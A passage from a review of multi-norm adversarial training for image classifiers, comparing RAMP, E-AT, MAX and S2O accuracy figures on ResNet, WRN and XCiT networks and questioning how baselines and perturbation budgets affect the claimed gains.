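RAMP's gains in fine-tuning are larger, but their size depends on which E-AT results are used as the baseline. In Jiang and Singh's tests, RAMP brought the WRN-70-16 to 53.3%, against 51.6% for E-AT. The E-AT figure is close to Croce and Hein's 51.2%, and Jiang and Singh used AutoAttack, so gradient masking probably did not inflate the original result. On ImageNet, Jiang and Singh measured 29.1% for RAMP and 23.4% for E-AT on XCiT-S, and 20.9% and 17.8% on the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50. Croce and Hein had reported higher E-AT results on these two networks,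 26.7% and 21.7%. Against those figures, RAMP's lead on XCiT-S shrinks from 5.7 to 2.4 points, and on the ResNet-50 E-AT is ahead by 0.8 points.

In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty to RAMP that discourages correlations between a network's weights. They tested it at Jiang and Singh's two alternative sets of budgets instead of the usual ones, so the results are not included in the ResNet-18 table above. The table below gives union accuracy for ResNet-18s trained from scratch.

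| L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets | E-AT | MAX | RAMP | RAMP with S²O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5 and 12 | 55.4% | 56.4% | 59.1% | 59.9% |
| 8/255, 1.5 and 12 | 25.5% | 35.6% | 37.1% | 37.5% |

S²O adds 0.8 and 0.4 points. Jin and colleagues don't report how much these results vary between runs, and gains this small could be due to chance.

The budgets matter far more than the choice between RAMP and S²O. With the smaller L-infinity budget, every method's union accuracy equals its L1 accuracy, so L1 attacks alone determine the result. Croce and Hein's L1-trained ResNet-18s kept 59.5% accuracy under L1 attacks and 64.9% under L2 attacks at the same budgets. If they also withstand most L-infinity attacks at 2/255, ordinary L1 training would do about as well as RAMP at the smaller budget, but neither comparison includes it.
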